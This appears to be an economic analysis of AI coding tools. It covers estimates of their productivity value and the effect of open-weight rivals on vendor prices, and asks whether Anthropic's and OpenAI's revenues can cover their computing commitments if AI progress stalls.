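The team first trained a program to tell human code from AI code. The human examples were Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) written in 2018, before capable AI tools existed, and some later ones known to be human work. To produce the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, and a different model wrote a new function from the description, so the two did roughly the same job. Given one function of each kind, the program would rate the AI's as more likely to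 be AI-written about 96 percent of the time. The team estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

The team then compared each developer's output across quarters, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to using it for 29 percent of their code was associated with a 3.6 percent rise in commits. The whole increase came from experienced developers, whose commits rose 6.2 percent. Newer developers used AI for more of their code but showed no significant gain. This contradicts several of the Copilot trials, in which junior developers gained most.

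To turn 3.6 percent into dollars, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated what American employers spend on coding, using a method described in *Who is using AI to code?*, the first version of the paper. They started with an official database that lists about 20 tasks for each of nearly 900 occupations and shows how often workers do them. They converted those frequencies into shares of working time, had a language model rate how much of each task was programming, and multiplied the result by employment and pay. For example, if 100,000 people earn $90,000 each and spend a fifth of their time on a task that is half programming, they add $900 million to the national total.

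The first version's totals ran from $440 billion to $746 billion in wages, depending on the wage data and the wording of the instructions to the language model. The published range for labour costs is $637 billion to $1,063 billion, about 1.4 times as high, presumably because it includes benefits. Multiplying this range by 3.6 percent gives $23 billion to $38 billion of extra code a year.

The team also estimated that the value would be $4 billion to $6 billion if AI helped only with Python. It would be $38 billion to $167 billion if AI's effect was as large as in several experiments, which implied gains of 6.0 to 15.7 percent at the same level of use. Frank Neffke, one of the researchers, called the main figure "likely a conservative estimate" in Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. Errors in detecting AI code tend to hide part of its effect,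 and the data end in 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

Other limits could push the estimate down. A commit can be a trivial correction or a month's work, and the researchers did not measure quality. Developers may use more AI in quarters when they have more to write, in which case the work would explain the AI use. Extra code may also lower the market price of code, which would help firms that buy it and hurt people who sell it. The researchers found that such price effects would mainly reduce their upper estimates.

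The labour cost is open to doubt too. Even its lower end is nearly twice the $338 billion that employers spend on software developers, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that coding is less than half of developers' work. Most of the labour cost must therefore come from other occupations. Testers, data scientists and engineers write a lot of code, but the language model may also have classified tasks as programming when they involve very little of it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues say that the highest wage totals came mainly from tasks the model had scored as only marginally related to programming.

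These estimates measure value, so they are comparable to the model's result before the vendor share is applied. Menlo estimates that companies spent about $4.4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025, or 12 to 19 percent of the value Daniotti estimated for the end of 2024. Spending has since risen to $34 billion, about as much as the 2024 tools were worth to the whole United States. The comparison is loose, because some of that money probably comes from other countries. Still, unless the gain has grown several times over since 2024, buyers are now keeping very little of it.

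### Gains that would keep growing

Large firms adopt new tools slowly, so many would still be adopting today's tools long after the models stopped improving. More than a third of the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study still had no Copilot licence two and a half years after its launch. Those that did usually bought licences for most of their technical staff. Coding agents are newer, so most of their adoption is probably still to come.

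Firms that already use AI coding tools could also use them more. Daniotti found little evidence that the benefit tails off or jumps at some level of use. If the gain kept rising in proportion to use, raising AI's share of American code from 29 to 60 percent with the tools of 2024 would double the gain to about 7.4 percent, worth $47 billion to $79 billion a year. This extrapolates far beyond the data and may overstate the gain, since developers presumably hand AI the tasks it does best first.

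Firms would also learn to get more from the same model. In the Ansible example, a planning tool cut an agent's token use by four-fifths without any change to the model. Companies could write the tests that agents need, speed up code review and find out which work repays the cost. A stall might make that easier, because the results of a year-long trial would still apply to the tools on sale when it ended, and a team could adapt its working methods to one model without starting again every few months. Daniotti points out that steam engines, electric motors and computers all took a long time to raise productivity across the economy because firms had to reorganise around them.

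If paid access reached 90 percent and the productivity gain rose from 10 to 15 percent, the tools would create $135 billion a year. If vendors still collected a quarter of that value, their revenue would rise from $15 billion to about $34 billion, which matches today's spending.

### Rivals that would catch up

Vendors would struggle to keep their quarter, because customers could soon get nearly the same models elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Raschka (2026) measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's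 Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

Open-weight models used to lag further behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on tests where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three months, so they would catch up in about that time if the closed models stopped improving and the makers of open-weight models kept up their pace. It could take longer if whatever stopped the leaders also slowed their followers. Benchmarks may also understate the gap, and Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. But even if catching up took two years, the leaders would lose their advantage during a long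 stall.

Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes the present market as a balance between two trends. The best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and people pay extra for that. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls steeply. If AI stopped improving, no new tasks would become possible, but open models would keep making existing ones cheaper.

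### How the premium disappears

The expected cost of a finished task, including developer time wasted on failed attempts, also limits what a closed vendor can charge. The vendor can raise its price until its cost per finished task matches the open model's. The table shows that limit as the open model improves, assuming that an attempt with the open model costs $0.50, the closed model succeeds nine times in ten, and each failure wastes about $17 of a developer's time.

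| Open model's success rate | Most the closed vendor can charge per attempt | Customer's cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.65 | $4.79 |
| 88% | $0.89 | $2.84 |
| 90% | $0.50 | $2.41 |

A lead of ten percentage points lets the closed vendor charge more than five times the open model's price. With a lead of two points, it can charge less than twice as much. By the time the open model has caught up, the customer's cost has halved and the vendor's revenue per attempt has fallen by about 80 percent, although the closed model works as well as before.

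A smaller version of this has already happened. Open models' share of the tokens American companies use rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September, while their share of model spending fell from 6 to 4 percent, as 岳 reports from Menlo's figures. The average price of open-model tokens fell by about two-thirds over the year to $0.13 per million, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. If companies paid the open price for all their tokens, they would spend 78 percent less. Vendors' revenue would recover only if companies used about four and a half times as many tokens.

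The gap in averages overstates the saving on difficult work, because companies can use small, cheap models for simple jobs. At the top of the market, an open-weight model is not always the cheapest choice. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

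OpenAI's price matches Moonshot's because OpenAI has cut it so much. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the reductions between June and September. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent five weeks after announcing it. GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 75 percent less to use than GPT-5.6 Sol did in June, mainly because re-reading cached text is much cheaper. The 2.7 million tokens of the Ansible repair would have cost about $1.94 at the June prices, compared with about $0.48 at GPT-6.1 Sol's.

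Woolf thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other, and that cheap open-weight models such as DeepSeek's added to the pressure. Developers can try another model on their own code by changing one setting. He also quotes Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5.5 needs less computing to run than Opus 5. A vendor whose costs fall as fast as its prices loses revenue but not necessarily profit margin, and running costs could keep falling if AI stopped improving.

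All these cuts came while models were still improving, and total spending rose anyway. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, whose service passes customers' requests to many models. The cost per token there fell to 43 percent of its April level, yet customers spent more, so they must have used more than twice as many tokens. He attributes this to models getting better faster than they got cheaper. If models stopped improving, demand could grow only through wider adoption and lower prices.

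The table shows what the market could be worth, using 10 million developers at $100,000 each. The last row assumes that competition cuts the vendor share from 25 to 5 percent.

| Case | Access | Gain | Vendor share | Vendors' revenue | Left for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 10% | 25% | $15 billion | $45 billion |
| Use spreads, prices hold | 90% | 15% | 25% | $34 billion | $101 billion |
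| Use spreads, prices fall | 90% | 15% | 5% | $7 billion | $128 billion |

In the last row, buyers keep nearly three times as much as at the starting point, while vendors earn less than half as much. A stall could therefore justify buyers' spending on the tools even if vendors fall far short of their forecasts.

Nick Patience, a technology analyst, writes in *Edition 15* (2026) that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A buyer who can credibly threaten to switch gets much of the benefit without switching. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a conference said open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping business customers control their costs while getting as much or more out of AI.

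### What would keep prices up

Large firms can't switch as easily as Woolf's developers, because the approvals that delayed many Copilot purchases presumably slow a change of supplier too. Those approvals protect a vendor much less when the firm has already approved its rival. At Rippling, which sells personnel software, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work of hundreds of engineers in May and OpenAI's did 16 percent. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* reports that the two vendors have since swapped positions, and links the change to OpenAI's lower prices.

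Anthropic has nevertheless tested how much customers will pay by taking a hard line on discounts once they use up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI has been more flexible, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. A market with only a few large sellers might avoid a price war, but the summer's price cuts suggest that would be hard.

Many buyers may also be unwilling to use the cheapest alternatives. 岳 reports that Chinese models account for 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models, and Kimi alone for 61 percent. A bank or a defence supplier may rule out Chinese models even if it could run them on its own computers. For such a buyer, the relevant gap is the six months between Ergo and the best closed models.

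Vendors can also charge for the software around the model, such as the agent itself, its security controls and its connections to a company's systems. If AI stopped improving, this software would account for more of the difference between products. But it has cheap rivals too. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Cursor raised its prices in the summer, some firms moved to Claude Code and others to open-source agent software that can cut coding bills by up to 97 percent. That is a best case, and a firm that runs its own tools has to pay engineers to maintain them.

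A deliberate slowdown that also covered the makers of open-weight models would protect prices most, because the leaders would keep their lead. Prices might also hold up if those makers stopped giving their work away. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from the open model it released in October. Companies with nothing to gain from free releases could stop them at any time, but they could not take back models people had already downloaded. Once one open-weight model had matched the best closed ones, it would hold prices down for the rest of the stall.

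## Whether the market can pay for the models and data centres

Falling prices would help buyers, but vendors' revenue has to cover the cost of running today's model, the cost of developing the next one, and contracts for computing power that last up to two decades.

### Serving, training and promising to buy

The cost of serving a model, which means answering customers' requests, rises and falls with use because every token takes some computing. Training the next model and running the experiments that lead up to it costs the same however many customers the model attracts, and the vendor pays before the model earns anything. Data centres take years to build, so vendors also sign long-term commitments to buy computing power that doesn't exist yet. These commitments become serving or training costs as suppliers deliver the capacity, so they aren't an additional cost.

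Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Serving took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, and research computing took about 60. Other costs, including pay and sales, took roughly another 30, so total costs slightly exceeded revenue.

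According to Rijo, Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of this year, a profit of $974 million in the second and a loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion.

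Anthropic's headline first-half loss of $80.7 billion is much less informative. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of it to non-cash changes in value. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules treat a rise in their value as a loss. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the business generated $3.45 billion in cash over those six months, after its small investments in equipment.

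### From $441 billion to $901 billion

Press reports of what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the October version of its prospectus left the total blank and reporters added up the contracts it described. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and calculated that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of that amount, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic filled in the blank in November, and the latest figure is $900.9 billion, in commitments that run to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

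| Total | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The part of seven contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Computing power from cloud companies |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The same, plus leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All computing commitments, going by the October filing |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations, going by the 10 November filing |

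Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion as they deliver capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Kahn's $475 billion also includes a deal with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Either side can cancel that deal with 90 days' notice, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026).

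Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total in the 2 November filing carried termination rights or conditions, such as the supplier raising the money to build, leaving about $680 billion without either. The filed totals exclude a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value.

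EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the payments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, a cumulative $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The payments therefore average about $117 billion a year between the end of the first year and the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. In the second quarter, its best so far, it took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio with a computing bill of $117 billion, it would need revenue of about $240 billion a year, three and a half times the third-quarter rate.

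Anthropic can cover a shortfall for a while. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, enough for nearly two years of payments at the coming year's rate even before its share sale in November.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI's finances look much weaker. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports, from figures the company gave investors, that third-quarter revenue rose almost 50 percent to $10 billion and the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the full operating loss, which is not the same as cash spent, was at least $13.5 billion.

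OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier reports that had put it near $70 billion. The company forecasts revenue of about $35 billion for the calendar year, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏* (董, 2026).

Anthropic's revenue isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI $80, though each would end up with $80.

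Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through cloud companies. If, for illustration, those companies kept a fifth of it, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about a tenth, to a little over $15 billion. 董 reports that investors tried to compare the two companies on the same basis but concluded that they didn't have enough information. The method changes revenue and profit margins but not the loss in dollars, so it can't explain why OpenAI loses so much more.

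OpenAI's growth also came partly from lower prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, a focus on agents and "aggressive price cuts".

### What $1.70 for every dollar leaves out

Menlo Ventures offers a reason for optimism about these bills. It estimates that AI brings in $1.70 of deployment revenue for every $1 spent on training models. It puts deployment spending at $176.8 billion a year, which implies about $104 billion of spending on training.

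Anthropic's accounts show first-half revenue of $1.68 for every dollar of research computing, almost exactly Menlo's figure, but also an operating loss of $693 million. The ratio leaves out staff pay, sales, the cloud companies' cut and the cost of serving customers. After the cost of serving customers alone, Anthropic had $1.43 left for each dollar of research computing.

The ratio also depends on both figures covering the same period. Menlo's revenue figure is the annual rate reached in September, but Menlo says the training money went into models "this year". If that means the calendar year, the ratio is too high. If deployment spending grew steadily until September, as assumed earlier for coding tools, and then stopped growing, it would total about $108 billion for 2026, and the ratio would fall to about $1.04.

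About three-tenths of the revenue also goes to application makers, cloud companies and others instead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which pay for training. But Menlo counts only business spending, so it omits consumer subscriptions, which also help pay for models. A model can also keep earning revenue after the year in which its developer trained it. The $1.70 is reasonable evidence that businesses want what the models do, but it doesn't show that developing them is profitable.

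### Coding revenue and the data centres

Cloud companies are spending the most. In May, Dubach estimated that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest nearly $690 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that by late October, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone planned to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion. Menlo's figure for coding revenue, $34.0 billion, is about 5 percent of either total.

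Coding has to cover only part of this amount. Some of the money pays for cloud services unrelated to AI, and Dubach estimates that $400 billion to $500 billion is for AI. Coding is also only about a fifth of business spending on AI deployment. The investment also lasts for years. Google's finance chief told investors that about 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years.

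If Google's split holds for $450 billion of AI investment, and the buildings last 20 years, the yearly cost is

(0.65 × 450)/6 + (0.35 × 450)/20 = $57 billion

before electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic spent about 74 percent of its first-half revenue on computing. If all coding vendors did the same, $34.0 billion of coding revenue would bring the owners of data centres about $25 billion a year, or 44 percent of that cost. That is a large contribution from one use of AI, but it would help to pay for only one year's building. Next year's investment adds another layer of cost, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

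Dubach also estimates that new capacity takes 18 to 24 months to earn revenue, so it is fairer to compare 2026 investment with 2028 revenue. In his strictest count, in May, he used only company filings and executives' statements and found $63.2 billion of AI revenue, 9.2 percent of the planned investment. At the peak of the 1990s telecom building boom, telecom companies' revenue was about 28 percent of their investment. Dubach calculates that AI revenue could plausibly reach $250 billion by 2028 if growth continued, which would be enough to pay off the investment over five or six years. Menlo's estimate of $176.8 billion includes private companies' sales that Dubach's strict count excluded, so although it suggests that revenue is growing fast enough, the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much revenue has grown.

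The cost has started to reduce the cloud companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment. The four in Fitzgerald's count had $62 billion over the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Their future sales also depend partly on the same AI developers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft expect to receive the $276.2 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend.

### Less training, lower prices

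A stall would remove much of the reason to spend on training, which is Anthropic's largest cost, but prices would fall as cheaper rivals caught up. The table applies several possible outcomes to Anthropic's first-half figures, in billions of dollars. It assumes that a stall would cut research computing to $2 billion and leave other costs the same, though some would rise or fall with sales.

| Case | Revenue | Serving | Research or idle capacity | Other costs | Operating result |
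|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 16.3 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Training falls, prices hold | 16.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.9 | +7.0 |
| Training falls, prices halve | 8.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Prices halve, unused capacity still owed | 8.2 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 | −8.8 |
| Prices halve, use triples on the spare capacity | 24.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | +7.4 |

The second row is closest to a deliberate slowdown that covered every developer, because the leaders would save on training and keep their advantage. A technical limit would be worse for them, because nobody would know at first whether it was permanent, and a developer that stopped training could lose its customers if a rival found a way past it. Research spending might therefore stay high for some time while prices fell.

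The third and fourth rows differ because of commitments to buy computing power. A vendor that stops training saves nothing on computing power it has already promised to buy, unless it can sell the capacity or use it to serve more customers. Serving more customers could work very well, as the last row shows, but only if lower prices and wider adoption tripled use. At half the price and with the same computing bill, use would have to roughly double for the vendor to break even.

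The problem could be much larger than the table suggests. Anthropic's computing costs in the first half were equivalent to $24 billion a year, and its obligations for the coming 12 months are nearly three times that, though some of that money may go toward equipment that lasts several years. Its customers have committed to spend far less. Kahn reports that Anthropic has tried to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments by offering cheaper tokens.

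If lenders lost confidence in a stall, suppliers that depend on borrowed money might fail to build, and Anthropic would escape part of the $213.8 billion in commitments that carries conditions or termination rights. It would also lose the capacity, but might not need it. The financial loss would fall on whoever had funded the data centres.

### How investors read the same accounts

Optimists stress that Anthropic has built a huge business while using up little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calls it profitable because its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, and he thinks growth probably picked up again after the third quarter. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter.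 Ten times that amount would still be less than 1 percent of their expenses. Anthropic's margins also support the optimists, since it could have halved its prices in the first half and still covered its serving costs three times over.

Pessimists answer that revenue must cover training as well as serving, since a vendor that stops training while its rivals continue will soon have nothing that customers will pay extra for. They also doubt that the revenue is secure. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts told Fried that much of this was probably distillation, in which a developer queries a model a huge number of times and trains its own on the answers. In that case, some of today's revenue comes from developers building cheaper rivals that would push down prices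 later.

The evidence supports the optimists on Anthropic's existing models, which earn far more than they cost to serve. It gives less support to commitments that assume revenue several times today's. Even if Anthropic received every dollar that businesses spend on AI coding, that would cover less than half of what it has to pay over the next year. The optimists' case therefore depends on other uses of AI also growing quickly, and most of those are harder to test automatically than code.
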